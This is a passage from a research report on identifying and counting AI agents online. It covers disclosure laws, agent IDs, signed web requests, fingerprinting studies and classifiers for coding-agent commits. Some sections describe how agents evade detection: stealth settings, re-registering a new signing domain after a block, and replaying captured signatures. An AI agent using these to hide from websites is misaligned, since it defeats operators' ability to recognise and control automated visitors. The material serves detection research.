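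Declarations on code platforms are also easy to fake. Anyone can type "Co-Authored-By: Claude" into a commit message, and nothing in the line proves that Claude was involved. People have less to gain from doing this than from posing as Googlebot, but none of these studies measures how often it happens.

### Disclosure laws

Some laws require AI systems to identify themselves, but only in certain situations. California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, prohibits people from using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A clear notice that the account is a bot is enough to comply. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, is broader. It requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious.

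Both rules concern disclosure to people. A notice in a chat window does not change the user-agent string in a server log, and an agent that only fetches pages may not be interacting with a person. Researchers are more likely to benefit on social platforms, where an operator might put the notice in an account's profile or posts, but the notice may be free text that no standard search will find.

The AI Act also separately requires machine-readable marks on generated text, images, audio and video. These marks could survive in a platform's stored content, but they would identify AI-generated content without showing whether the account holder is an agent, since people also post such content. At the end of 2025, only three of the 30 agents in the index supported such marks. Staufer and colleagues also found that business platforms generally leave disclosure to their customers, so agents built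 on the same product may differ in whether they disclose anything.

### The direction of the bias

Two errors determine how far a count of declared agents is from the truth. If N is the true number of agents, d is the share of them that declare themselves in a way the researcher can recognise, and S is the number of false declarations, then:

declared agents = dN + S

A count based on agents' own declarations is too low when undeclared agents outnumber false declarations. This is very likely on GitHub, because many users can turn off an agent's signature and few have a reason to fake one. Horikawa and colleagues therefore advise researchers to treat signature-based counts as a lower bound. Counts on websites are probably also too low for agents as a whole, because few agents publish a stable identity. But the count for a single well-known agent can be too high, particularly on a site the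 real agent seldom visits, where a few impostors could account for most of the traffic under its name.

Differences between products in d, the share of agents that declare themselves, also distort the products' apparent shares of activity on a platform. Suppose two products have 500 agents each. If 95% of the first product's agents declare themselves and 20% of the second's do, a researcher who counts declarations will find 475 and 100. The first product will seem to have 83% of the agents when it has half. Collecting more data will not help, because the larger sample will have the same imbalance.

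Operators also differ in whether they leave an agent's marks in place. Those who do are mostly people who kept the default settings or had no reason to hide their use of an agent. Those who removed the marks may work in projects that ban AI contributions, or may prefer tidy commit messages. Their agents could behave differently from the declared ones, so a study of declared agents should state that it covers only those agents and report results separately for each product and each kind of mark.

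## What do agent identifiers and signed requests prove?

Most of the labels agents use to identify themselves are plain text that anyone can copy. Researchers have proposed agent identifiers, which would attach a checkable record to each agent. Meanwhile, internet companies have started using Web Bot Auth, a protocol for signing web requests. Field researchers could learn much more from an identifier than from a signature, but signatures have already begun to appear in website traffic.

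### What an identifier would contain

Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI led three papers on agent identifiers. One of them, *Visibility into AI Agents*, describes an identifier as something attached to an agent's outputs, such as a watermark in an image or a header in a web request. It could go on everything the agent does or only on significant actions such as purchases. It could name a particular agent or show only that some agent was involved. The website, a bank, a regulator or other agents might read it.

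The identifier could also link to an "agent card" with information about:

- the underlying system, such as test results, past incidents and the model it was built from
- the specific instance, such as its goal, its tools and permissions, and whether a person or another agent started it
- the people and companies involved, including the user, the developers and the provider of the computing hardware

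A researcher who could read these cards would have little left to infer about the model or the operator.

*IDs for AI Systems* describes a more concrete design, in which each instance has its own identifier. For a first version, Chan and colleagues suggest adding only the system's documentation, a database of its past incidents, and the links between an agent and its sub-agents.

A reader of an agent's ID has to know that nobody altered it, that its stated author issued it, and that it belongs to this instance and wasn't copied from another. Existing cryptography can help with all three, but it cannot make the ID's contents accurate. For example, by April 2024 OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's published documentation, so a genuine ID could describe the wrong version.

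*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds "identity binding", verifying the identity of a person or company and linking an agent to them. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only for a good reason, such as a legal claim.

### Incentives and privacy

Operators gain little from giving their agents IDs unless someone rewards or requires it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require IDs for large financial transactions, online services could slow down visitors without one, and large companies could avoid dealing with agents that lack them. Encrypted web connections spread partly through similar pressure, because browsers warned people about sites without them. But the paper recommends only limited experiments for now and argues that services should stay open to agents without IDs. Even under this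 proposal, a log would contain many unidentified agents.

The main objection to agent identifiers is privacy. The times and details of an agent's actions can reveal who its user is. A company's list of which ID belongs to which customer could leak, or a government could demand it. Websites could also track an ID across visits, much as they track people with cookies. Chan and colleagues warn in *Visibility into AI Agents* that if agents take over many everyday tasks, information about agents may amount to information about their users.

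They therefore propose giving each party the least detail it needs, from summary statistics up to records that name the user. Their example of justified access is the CFTC, the US regulator of futures markets, which collects the identities of large traders to combine their activity across accounts and brokers. A regulator with similar access to agent IDs could count operators directly. An outside researcher would more likely receive summary statistics, which would not show whether two accounts have the same operator.

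### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is much narrower. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is still drafting it. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the working-group draft of 1 September 2026. A signed request looks roughly like this, with invented and shortened values:

```
GET /shoes/42 HTTP/1.1
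Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1790000000;expires=1790000060;
    keyid="x7Qd...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:k3Vz...:
```

The process has five steps:

1. The signer creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed path on a web domain it controls.
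2. The agent's software uses the private key to sign the request. The signature has to cover the site's domain or the full page address, along with the location of the public key. It also carries a start time, an expiry time and a code that identifies the key.
3. The server reads the Signature-Agent line and fetches the public keys from that domain, unless it already has a recent copy.
4. The server picks the key that matches the code and checks the signature against the request.
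5. The server classes the request as verified, invalid or unverified. "Invalid" means that the check failed, for instance because the signature had expired. "Unverified" means that the server could not complete the check, usually because it could not get the key.

Researchers should count invalid and unverified requests separately. If a signer's key page goes offline, many of its genuine requests may become unverified at once, and researchers who combined the two groups could mistake the outage for an increase in impersonation.

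### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature shows that someone who holds a key published at that URL signed the covered parts of the request. This is much better evidence than a user-agent string, because an impostor who copies the headers cannot sign new requests.

However, an impostor may be able to reuse an old signature. If the signature covers only the site's domain, anyone who captures it can attach it to requests for other pages on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which checks signatures for many websites, suggests about a minute. A signature that appears on many different requests in a log is therefore worth investigating.

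Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. If somebody registers a domain that sounds like a well-known AI company, publishes a key there and signs every request correctly, every signature will be valid. To connect the domain to the company, a researcher needs other evidence, such as the company's own documentation.

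The signature also doesn't show that a language model is involved. The draft uses "agent" for any software that makes web requests, and its examples are the Chromium browser and curl. A conventional crawler can sign requests in the same way. In this report's terms, Web Bot Auth helps with attribution because it ties a request to a domain, but identification requires other evidence.

### Why an agent can start afresh

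Websites identify a signer by its URL, so they will still recognise it after it replaces its keys. But a signer can also abandon the URL, register another domain and publish a new key there. It needs nobody's permission, because Meunier and Major designed the protocol for parties with no earlier relationship. They do not try to prevent such changes, and describe the protocol as meant for honest clients that want websites to recognise them.

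If a site blocks an agent, the agent can return under a new signing URL with a valid signature. The log will then show two signers, and nothing in the signatures will connect them. The number of signing URLs can therefore exceed the number of organisations behind them.

### What signed logs can and cannot count

A researcher with logs of signed requests can count the verified requests from each URL, see which pages they reached and follow the signer over time. Sites that pool their logs can also recognise the same signer across all of them, even when its IP addresses change.

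A single URL can still cover many operators. Rijo reports that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which companies run their own agents, signs all its browser traffic with one key, although Amazon plans separate keys for customers. Until then, agents from many companies could look like one signer. A request can also have two signatures, for example one from an agent and one from the remote browser it uses, and a researcher who added up requests by URL would count that request twice.

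The table compares an agent card with a valid signature.

| Information | Proposed agent card | Valid Web Bot Auth signature |
|---|---|---|
| Service or company | Named among the actors involved | A domain, which other evidence may link to a company |
| Model | Described with the underlying system | Missing |
| Instance | Its own identifier | Missing |
| User | Possible, with restricted access | Missing |
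| Goal and permissions | Possible | Missing, unless the agent signs an extra statement |
| Related agents | Links to the agents that created it or that it created | At most, another signer of the same request |

Signed requests omit the user's identity partly by design. Meunier and Major point out that a key tied to one person would expose that person to tracking, and that a key for a company or role avoids this. An agent may sign extra headers, such as one stating its purpose. The signature would prove that the signer made the statement, but not that it is true.

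Signatures can be hard to verify from old logs. A standard server log does not keep the signature headers, and signers remove old keys from their public lists. If a company such as Cloudflare checks signatures before requests reach the site, the result may not appear in the site's own logs. Researchers who plan to use signatures should save the headers, the public keys and the result of each check from the first day.

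### Who signs so far

At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the AI Agent Index that signed its requests. Several large companies have since started signing requests. Google signs some requests from Google-Agent, which visits pages on users' behalf. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google still advises sites to rely mainly on IP addresses, domain lookups and user-agent strings.

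Meta seems to have begun signing some requests around 12 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Jérôme Segura of DataDome, a bot-detection company, saw signatures on requests from Muse, Meta's personal agent, and from Meta-WebIndexer, a search crawler. Only a relatively small number of Meta's requests were signed, and Meta had not announced the change.

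More websites can now check signatures because the companies that serve or protect them, including Cloudflare, Vercel, Shopify, DataDome and Akamai, have added support. Akamai describes its checks in *The new reality of automated traffic*. These companies may label the same traffic differently, though. Cloudflare, for example, counts traffic as verified only after the signer has registered its key directory, so it might not count a request with a valid signature.

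The share of agent traffic that is signed may be much higher than the share of products that sign. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports that DataDome recorded 58.2 million requests from browser-based agents in September 2026. ChatGPT's cloud browser was the largest source, and Muse made up 33%. If OpenAI signs all of ChatGPT's requests, then at least 33% of the agent traffic that DataDome recognised was signed by one company. But DataDome's total leaves out any agent that it mistook for a person.

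### Schemes that bind an agent to a user or a payment

Other proposals would link an agent to its user, which Web Bot Auth does not do. *Towards an Agent-First Web* proposes a request header with a token that ties the agent to a person's existing account without revealing who the person is. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends checking both the operator's signature and a record of what the user allowed the agent to do.

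Payment companies have moved faster. In October 2025, Cloudflare worked with Visa on its Trusted Agent Protocol and with Mastercard on Agent Pay. Both are schemes for purchases by agents, and both use the same signing method as Web Bot Auth. PayPal, Google and Amazon have also launched protocols for agents that buy things (Srinivasan, 2026, *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*).

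These schemes could provide good evidence about purchases, because a payment has to come from somebody's account. They would provide less evidence about an agent's other activity. In DataDome's sample of Muse traffic, 8.9% of requests reached sensitive pages, and 81% of those were for forms, so only about 1.7% of all requests went to other sensitive pages, such as those for logging in, opening an account, filling a cart or paying. A site could connect a purchase to earlier requests in the same session, but sessions without a purchase would remain unidentified. Banks and shops would also own the payment records, and they have little reason to share them with researchers.

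### Would identifiers solve the measurement problem?

*Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that summary statistics from identifiers could show governments and the public how widely agents operate in high-risk settings. This would work if nearly all agents had identifiers. With partial adoption, the statistics would cover only the agents whose developers or operators chose to use them.

Suppose that a researcher wants to know how often agents open pages that a site has asked automated visitors to avoid. Of 10,000 agent visits, 2,000 are signed, and 5% of those break the rule. Among the 8,000 unsigned visits, 40% do. The true rate is 33%, but a study of signed visits would report 5%. In general:

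error = (1 − s) × (signed rate − unsigned rate)

If a researcher uses only signed visits to estimate how often agents do something, a larger sample would not reduce the error from leaving out unsigned visits. The researcher also cannot calculate that error, because the rate among unsigned visits is unknown. Suppose the rate among signed visits is 5%. Even if the researcher knew that 20% of agent visits were signed, the true rate across all agent visits could be anywhere from 1% to 81%, depending on what the unsigned agents did.

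Wider adoption of signing reduces the error, but the signed sample may still omit the agents that matter most. If 90% of visits were signed and the two rates stayed the same, the true rate would be 8.5%, fairly close to the 5% in the signed sample. But almost half of the violations would come from the 10% of visits that were unsigned.

Signed and unsigned agents are likely to differ because signing makes an agent easier to recognise. This helps a developer who wants access to shops and publishers, but not one whose agent sites are trying to block. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* (2026) describes a report by the security company Thales, which found that attackers use self-hosted or modified models that do not identify themselves as AI agents. Legitimate agents can also go unidentified. Loosemore points out that some work inside the user's own browser and may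 appear to a website only as an ordinary logged-in customer.

Agents with identifiers don't necessarily behave better than agents without them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites a 2009 study of websites with a privacy certificate from TRUSTe, a company that often failed to check the sites' policies. The certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than sites without the certificate, perhaps because dubious sites had more to gain from it. The comparison is loose because Web Bot Auth doesn't certify conduct, but a dishonest operator could also use a valid signature to appear respectable.

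Partial adoption also distorts trends, much as a new default setting distorts trends in commit trailers. If Meta signs a growing share of Muse's requests, signed traffic will rise even if people use Muse no more than before. Unsigned traffic is also unsuitable as a human comparison group. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature doesn't show that the sender is a person or that it is an agent trying to hide.

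A legal requirement would help most where every user of a service must already identify themselves, as at a bank. Elsewhere it would be hard to enforce, because a website that also serves people and ordinary programs cannot demand an ID from every visitor and must first work out which ones are agents. Chan and colleagues suggest tests similar to CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from machines) as a stopgap, but acknowledge that these work only if agents behave differently from people and other bots.

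## Can a website tell an AI agent from a person or an ordinary bot?

Many agents neither sign their requests nor use a recognisable name, so a website has to work out what they are from the traffic itself. Security companies have long used fingerprints to detect ordinary bots this way. In laboratory tests published in 2026, fingerprints separated agents from people and bots almost perfectly. Those tests used a few products on a few prepared sites, and there is little evidence that fingerprints work as well on everyday traffic.

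### Five layers of evidence

A server receives evidence about a visitor in a fixed order, starting with the IP address, which depends on where the agent runs. An agent on the user's computer has the user's address, while one in its developer's cloud may connect from a data centre, which address-lookup services can usually recognise. Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent always reached their sites through a single network. The cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern, two agents that operate a web browser, came from 35 and 34 different networks, because both can route their traffic through home internet connections. The study's lookup service classed only 1–2% of these two agents' addresses as data centres.

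The TLS handshake comes next and sets up the encrypted connection. The visitor's software starts it by sending an unencrypted message that lists the encryption methods and options it supports. The message's contents depend mostly on the software library that makes the connection, and a widely used tool called JA4 condenses them into a short code. ChatGPT Agent offered 28 encryption methods, compared with 15 for ordinary Chrome, and no other tool in the study by Fayolle and colleagues had its JA4 code. Agents that ran in the local copy of Chrome had the same codes as Chrome used by a person.

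The handshake can also reflect the host computer more than the agent. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, four agents preferred one encryption method and two preferred another. The study attributes the difference to whether the host computer had hardware support for the second method. Moving an agent to another computer could therefore change its fingerprint.

Once the connection is open, each request carries HTTP headers, such as the user-agent string, the preferred language and the reason for the request. The browser or download library writes most of them, though a harness can change them. In the same study, the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents identified their browser as "HeadlessChrome", a form of Chrome that runs without a visible window, and left out the language header that browsers normally send. Browser Use included that header, but 89% of its requests combined other headers in ways that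 no real browser would. For example, the headers might mark a request as being for an image embedded in a page but also indicate that no page led to it.

The study also reports that every agent sent its headers in a different order almost every time, and suggests that agents rearrange them as they reason. That explanation is doubtful, because the model does not write the headers. The logging software may have scrambled the order.

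If the visitor's software runs the page's scripts, the site can also read browser attributes such as screen size, fonts, time zone and the number of processor cores. Cloud agents often run on near-identical virtual machines, so their attributes look similar from one visit to the next. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Agent had 13 processor cores and a 1280 × 960 pixel screen, and Fayolle and colleagues independently recorded the same values. An agent on a user's computer mostly shows that computer's attributes.

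The last layer is behaviour on the page. This depends heavily on the harness, which determines how text gets into a form and how the pointer reaches a button. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent pasted its text, while Claude for Chrome normally filled a whole field at once. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed keys, with average gaps of only 1 to 10 milliseconds. Skyvern's pattern comes from its source code, which inserts all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once and types the rest at 10-millisecond intervals.

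All seven agents in that study moved the pointer to its target in a single jump, whereas people moved it along a continuous path. How an agent scrolled seemed to depend on how it read the page. Agents that could read the page's code tended to jump directly to an element, while those that relied on screenshots tended to scroll in short bursts.

A website can learn more from these signals about the software that operates the browser than about the language model. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, traced their agent's most distinctive features to Playwright, a common browser-automation tool. Playwright clicks and scrolls without the stream of small events that a physical mouse produces. An ordinary bot that uses Playwright can also lack these events.

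| Layer | What mainly produces it | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Where the agent runs and how its traffic is routed | The site and every network on the way; standard logs keep it |
| TLS handshake | The connection library, sometimes the host machine | The site and every network on the way; standard logs omit it |
| HTTP headers | The browser or download library, with changes by the harness | The site; standard logs keep only a few |
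| Browser attributes | The browser and the machine it runs on | A site whose scripts the visitor runs |
| Typing, scrolling, pointer | The harness and its automation tool | A site whose scripts the visitor runs |

A company that relays a site's traffic, such as Cloudflare, can see the first three layers before the site does. The site may then receive Cloudflare's handshake instead of the visitor's. This happened when Fayolle and colleagues used the download programs curl and wget to visit one of their protected sites.

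### Three experiments with browsing agents

Wang and colleagues built a site with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Each of seven agents made 1,000 visits, split equally among the tasks, and 56 undergraduates provided 546 sessions on their own computers. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. It had an F1 of 0.82 using browser attributes alone and 0.999 using behaviour alone, and it made no errors using both.

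Most of the mix-ups based on browser attributes were between one agent and another. Atlas (OpenAI's browser agent), Browser Use and Claude for Chrome looked identical when they ran on the same Mac. No student's browser matched an agent's, but Wang and colleagues point out that this is partly because the students and agents used different computers.

The training and test sessions used the same tasks, prompts and agent machines. When the researchers instead trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score from behaviour alone fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flight booking. The classifier had therefore learned partly how each agent behaves in general and partly how it behaves in a particular task. Adding browser attributes raised the scores to between 0.93 and 0.97, although the agents still ran on the same machines in training and testing.

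The same researchers then switched on two of Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots. The controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, and the other six completed all three tasks. Manus is on Cloudflare's public list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised its declared identity. The comparison favours the researchers' own classifier, which was trained on these seven agents. It also covers only Cloudflare's free service.

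*Whose Agent Are You?* tested a system called MARK on six agents, with 30 runs each. Each agent received the same prompt to visit seven pages in order. Thirty people visited the same pages, and three conventional crawlers made 30 visits each. The classifier, an ensemble of decision trees, trained on 29 runs of each agent and was tested on the remaining one, in rotation. It correctly identified every agent run and every human session, both from behaviour alone and from all the features together.

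That 100% excludes the crawlers, which left no behavioural data because they did not run the page's scripts. The scores for the other layers include the crawlers, which were easy to recognise there. The average F1 for the TLS handshake was 0.74 with the crawlers, but about 0.64 for the agents and people alone. The classifier recognised none of the Gemini runs from either the handshake or the headers.

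The study's design also made some visitors easier to tell apart than they would be elsewhere. All 30 people used the same laptop, which belonged to the authors, so the classifier could learn to treat that laptop's handshakes and headers as signs of a human. Four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs, and the behavioural features include which pages a visitor opened. Part of the perfect score may therefore depend on this particular list of pages.

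MARK also needed time, and its F1 with all features was only a little over 60% after three requests. A website gets headers and handshakes almost at once, but it has to collect behaviour over time. In Wang and colleagues' study, scores levelled off after about a minute with browser attributes and behaviour together, and after about three minutes with behaviour alone. Many field visits are shorter than that. For example, most of the coding agents in Borysenko's server test made no more than four requests.

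Fayolle and colleagues compared six agents with download programs, conventional browser automation and people. They started 1,449 visits, including 40 human visits that they made themselves on the same two Linux computers that ran the local agents. Leaving out the download programs, they trained a classifier on 80% of the usable visits and tested it on the rest, using ten random splits. Machines and prompts overlapped between the training and test visits, and each test set would have had only about eight human visits.

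Having people and agents share computers made the test stricter, because the classifier could not recognize the local agents by their address or handshake. But the set-up could still differ between human and agent visits. The most common screen size was 2560 × 1440 for the human visits and 1920 × 1080 for three local agents. If this only reflects which monitor the researchers had plugged in, the classifier could have learned to tell monitors apart.

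The table gives the F1 scores from the three experiments. They are not directly comparable, because each study had different agents and classes.

| Evidence | Wang and colleagues | *Whose Agent Are You?* | Fayolle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | – | – | 0.54 |
| TLS handshake | – | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Request timing | – | 0.85 | – |
| HTTP headers | – | 0.79 | Included with browser attributes |
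| Browser attributes | 0.82 | – | 0.93 |
| Behaviour on the page | 0.999 | 1.00 | – |
| All layers in the study | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

### Separating agents from ordinary bots

Many existing detectors have only two labels, human and bot. Choudhary and colleagues trained four such classifiers and tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser. Three classifiers each labelled 30% to 39% of the sessions as human. The fourth labelled them all as bots, though the researchers think it relied on features that happened to be missing from the sessions. Using a two-label detector to remove bots could therefore leave many agents in the "human" group.

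When Choudhary and colleagues added agents as a third label, their classifiers identified every agent session. The test was easier than it sounds because the human sessions came from a separate dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs, the bots were simulated, and all the agent sessions used one model and one automation tool. A classifier could have separated the groups partly by their tasks or by how researchers had recorded the sessions.

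*Proof-of-Agentness* is a better test in this respect, because people, bots and agents all did the same shopping tasks. It covered 720 visits by 12 people, six types of bot and three types of agent. The classifiers were trained on data from two tasks and eight of the people, then tested on the third task and the other four people. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy, and all their errors were mix-ups between bots and agents.

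In this study, bots and agents that used the same automation tools had identical TLS and header fingerprints, and an ordinary copy of Chrome matched several of those fingerprints. Agents and bots differed mostly in the pattern and pace of their actions. The median gap between requests was 3.2 seconds for an agent and 0.4 seconds for a bot. But *Proof-of-Agentness* treats timing as unreliable, because a programmer can easily make a bot pause.

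A site can also give visitors a test. The study's test had 100 questions about short reports, which should be easy for a language model and hard for a simple script. Eight models answered 96.5% correctly, while two scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly. A correct answer is evidence that a language model or a person took part at that moment. It doesn't show that a model is choosing the visitor's actions, because a script could call a model for the test and then continue without it. Researchers who have only existing logs can't use such a test.

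### Attempts at concealment

Some agents offer "stealth" settings meant to make automation less visible. Fayolle and colleagues tested these against several defences, including CAPTCHAs, a check that makes the browser solve a computing problem, and Cloudflare's free tools. The settings often backfired. For example, Browser Use passed Google's reCAPTCHA and Cloudflare's bot blocking in its ordinary cloud mode but failed both in stealth mode, partly because the stealth traffic came from data-centre addresses with a poor reputation.

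The stealth mode of Crawl4AI, a crawler that uses a language model, got through Cloudflare's bot blocking, which had stopped the ordinary mode, but failed two checks that the ordinary mode had passed. Stealth is generally difficult because the layers have to agree with one another. A setting that changes one attribute and leaves related ones alone can create a combination that hardly any real browser has.

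An agent that gets past a site's defences may still be recognisable. OpenClaw and one version of Claude for Chrome got past every defence in the study, but the researchers' classifier could still recognise them from their browser attributes. The study also counted 20 attempts as blocked because Claude for Chrome declined to solve one type of CAPTCHA, so a block doesn't always mean that the site has detected an agent.

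Choudhary and colleagues also found that their classifiers still caught every agent when its pointer movements were disguised, because the automation tool left other traces. These results don't show that determined concealment fails, because the stealth settings were off-the-shelf products and *Whose Agent Are You?* did not test an operator who was trying to avoid its classifier. Wang and colleagues expect behavioural differences to shrink as agents become more humanlike. Researchers should assume that careless or indifferent operators are easier to detect by fingerprint than careful ones.

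### What a plain server log can reveal

Most researchers have neither handshakes nor in-page data, so Van Boxem, Barbette and colleagues tried to detect bots from standard server logs alone (*Shy Guys*, 2026). Their logs covered about 4.6 million requests to websites in several countries, with 54,945 different user-agent strings.

The method checks the user-agent string against lists of known bots and flags strings that no modern browser would send, such as those with a browser version at least two years out of date. It also checks for requests for the favicon, the small icon in a browser tab, which people's browsers normally fetch but many scraping programs don't.

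The method detected 67.7% of bot traffic with a false positive rate of 3%, while a list of bot names from Cloudflare detected only 8.4% of the same traffic. Van Boxem and colleagues took their human examples from a university's learning platform and their bots from a decoy site that people had no reason to visit. They checked the favicon idea separately by comparing the daily number of addresses that fetched the icon with the number that submitted coursework. The two numbers had a correlation of 0.87 over 11 days, but this doesn't prove that the same addresses did both.

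The study covers bots in general, so its 67.7% is not an estimate of the share of AI agents that the method would catch. An agent in an up-to-date, visible browser would normally send a current user-agent string and fetch the icon, so the method would probably treat it as a person. The method would flag a coding agent that appears as "axios/1.8.4", but it would not distinguish that agent from other bots.

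### Why field accuracy is likely to be lower

The three experiments with browsing agents were closed-set tests. Wang and colleagues say their system is not designed to recognise agents outside its training data as separate products, so it would label a new agent as one of the seven it was trained on or as a person. Their test with a new task suggests that a new website would also cause errors, even for agents in the training data.

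The human groups were narrow too, consisting of students, volunteers on one laptop, or the researchers themselves. Real visitors include phone users, who have no mouse, and people who paste an address, let the browser fill in a form or navigate with the keyboard, all of which can resemble an agent's behaviour.

Small human samples also leave the false positive rate uncertain, even when a classifier makes no mistakes. If a test finds no errors in n independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. *Proof-of-Agentness* tested 24 human visits, so its false positive rate for people could be as high as about 12%. The limit is about 10% for the 30 people in *Whose Agent Are You?* and about 3% for the roughly 109 human test sessions in the study by Wang and colleagues. All three limits are optimistic, because repeated visits by one person, or by many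 people on one laptop, are not independent.

These limits are far too loose for a site where agents are rare. The earlier example, with 1% agents, needed a false positive rate of about 0.1%. To support a claim that the rate is that low, researchers would need to test about 3,000 human sessions from different people and get no false positives.

Products also change, and the studies report different behavior for some of them. Skyvern pressed keys when Wang and colleagues tested it, but in *Whose Agent Are You?* it entered text without keystrokes. ChatGPT's agent pasted text in Wang and colleagues' tests but typed it character by character in the other study. Differences in version, settings or task could explain this, but a classifier trained on one study's data could still fail on the other's. Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools within four months. *Whose Agent Are You?*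 does not test later versions, so it is unknown how quickly its accuracy would decline.

Agents that run in the user's own browser are especially hard to tell from the user. Claude for Chrome is a browser extension, so it has the user's address, handshake and browser attributes, and can inherit the user's cookies. Behaviour may be the only layer that distinguishes the agent from the user, and a single session can include both if the user takes over. A field study based on the other layers will therefore detect cloud agents more easily than local ones and overstate the popularity of cloud products.

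Many field datasets lack the behavioural layer, so researchers have to rely more on signals such as timing. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, timing worked fairly well once a visit was complete, with an overall F1 of 0.85, but the F1 for people was only 0.54. After only the first few requests, the overall F1 was around 0.3.

Fayolle and colleagues applied their classifier to real traffic from unsolicited visitors to their sites between January and May 2026, outside the weeks of their experiment. The visitors included search crawlers, AI crawlers and security scanners, and most ran no scripts. The classifier found no clear match with any of the six agents. Perhaps no agents visited, since the researchers had not advertised the sites. The classifier could also have missed some, and the researchers could not check because they had no independent record of who the visitors were.

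## Can an agent be recognised from the code and text it contributes?

Researchers who lack network and browser data still have what the accounts contributed, such as code, commit messages and posts. GitHub is a good place to test whether this is enough to identify an agent, because many agents there declare themselves. A researcher can hide the declarations and check whether a classifier still recognises the agents. Three studies from 2026 tested such classifiers, which did worse as the tests came closer to field conditions.

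### Telling five known agents apart

The January study, *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026), used 33,580 pull requests by the five agents in AIDev. It described each request with 41 features, such as description length, the number of files changed and the share of commit messages with more than one line. A classifier made of many small decision trees trained on four fifths of the requests and predicted the agent behind each of the rest, with each fifth held out in turn. Its F1 was 97.2%.

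That figure is an average weighted by the number of requests each agent made. Codex made 65% of the requests and had an F1 of 0.99. Claude Code made 1.4% and had an F1 of 0.67, because the classifier mistook 137 of Claude Code's 458 requests for Devin's. If the classifier had missed Claude Code entirely, the weighted average would have dropped by only about one percentage point. Weighting the five agents equally gives an average F1 of about 0.89.

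The classifier was tested only on telling known agents apart. The data contained no pull requests by people, so the result doesn't show that it can tell an agent from a person. Ghaleb also didn't remove the identifying marks that the agents had left in the text.

### Removing the declarations

For AgenTag, published in August, Ghaleb returned to the same pull requests and first removed the marks in three steps. These steps deleted trailers and "Generated with" lines, then links to the tools' websites and standard template text, and finally any remaining mentions of the tools' names.

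Doing this before calculating the features changed some of them greatly. The share of multi-line commit messages fell from 55% to 2% for Copilot and from 84% to 28% for Devin, because a trailer turns a one-line message into a longer one. This had been the most important feature in the January study, so its classifier had partly measured disclosure. The January paper also said that Codex writes extensive multi-line messages, but AgenTag found the opposite, with a median of 35 characters per Codex message. The earlier analysis had measured how well the feature separated Codex from the others, but not in which direction.

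Without the marks, the weighted F1 was still 0.96, while macro F1, which counts each agent equally, was 0.84. In a text-only version of the classifier, removing the marks lowered F1 by about 0.01 for Codex and Copilot, but from 0.72 to 0.45 for Claude Code. AIDev identifies Claude Code by its trailer, so a classifier trained with the trailer in its input is partly reproducing the label.

The remaining clues were mostly habits. Copilot opened 97% of its pull requests with an "Initial plan" commit, and Claude Code's commit messages had a median length of 231 characters, against 58 for the next agent. Code alone identified agents much less well than text alone, with an F1 of 0.59 against 0.89 on a more evenly balanced sample. Three other ways of representing the code did no better. Studies of human programmers have instead found that code style is the best clue to authorship. Ghaleb suggests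 that developers have optimised agents to write conventional code, so the agents differ in their descriptions instead.

AgenTag also distinguished agents from people, with an F1 of 0.89 on equal numbers of each. Part of that score could reflect where the pull requests came from, since AIDev drew its human examples from more popular repositories. When the comparison was limited to repositories that contained both groups, and no repository appeared in both the training and test data, the F1 from the pull request's title and description was 0.81.

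Ghaleb also tested AgenTag on unseen agents by training it on four agents and measuring whether requests by the fifth looked unlike all four. The average AUC was 0.84, so AgenTag can often detect an unfamiliar agent among familiar ones. This test had no human requests either, so it doesn't show whether AgenTag can tell a new agent from a person.

### Agents at their real frequency

In October, Horikawa and colleagues tried to separate individual agent commits from human ones with a classifier. They tested it on repositories it had never seen, with agent commits as rare as they are in practice. Their full collection had 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories. The main test used 2.7 million of them, from June 2025 to August 2026. Agents made 5.9% of these.

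With the signatures removed, a classifier that used 32 numerical features had an AUC of 0.792. The best of several classifiers used the words in the message and the code, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere, and had an AUC of 0.859.

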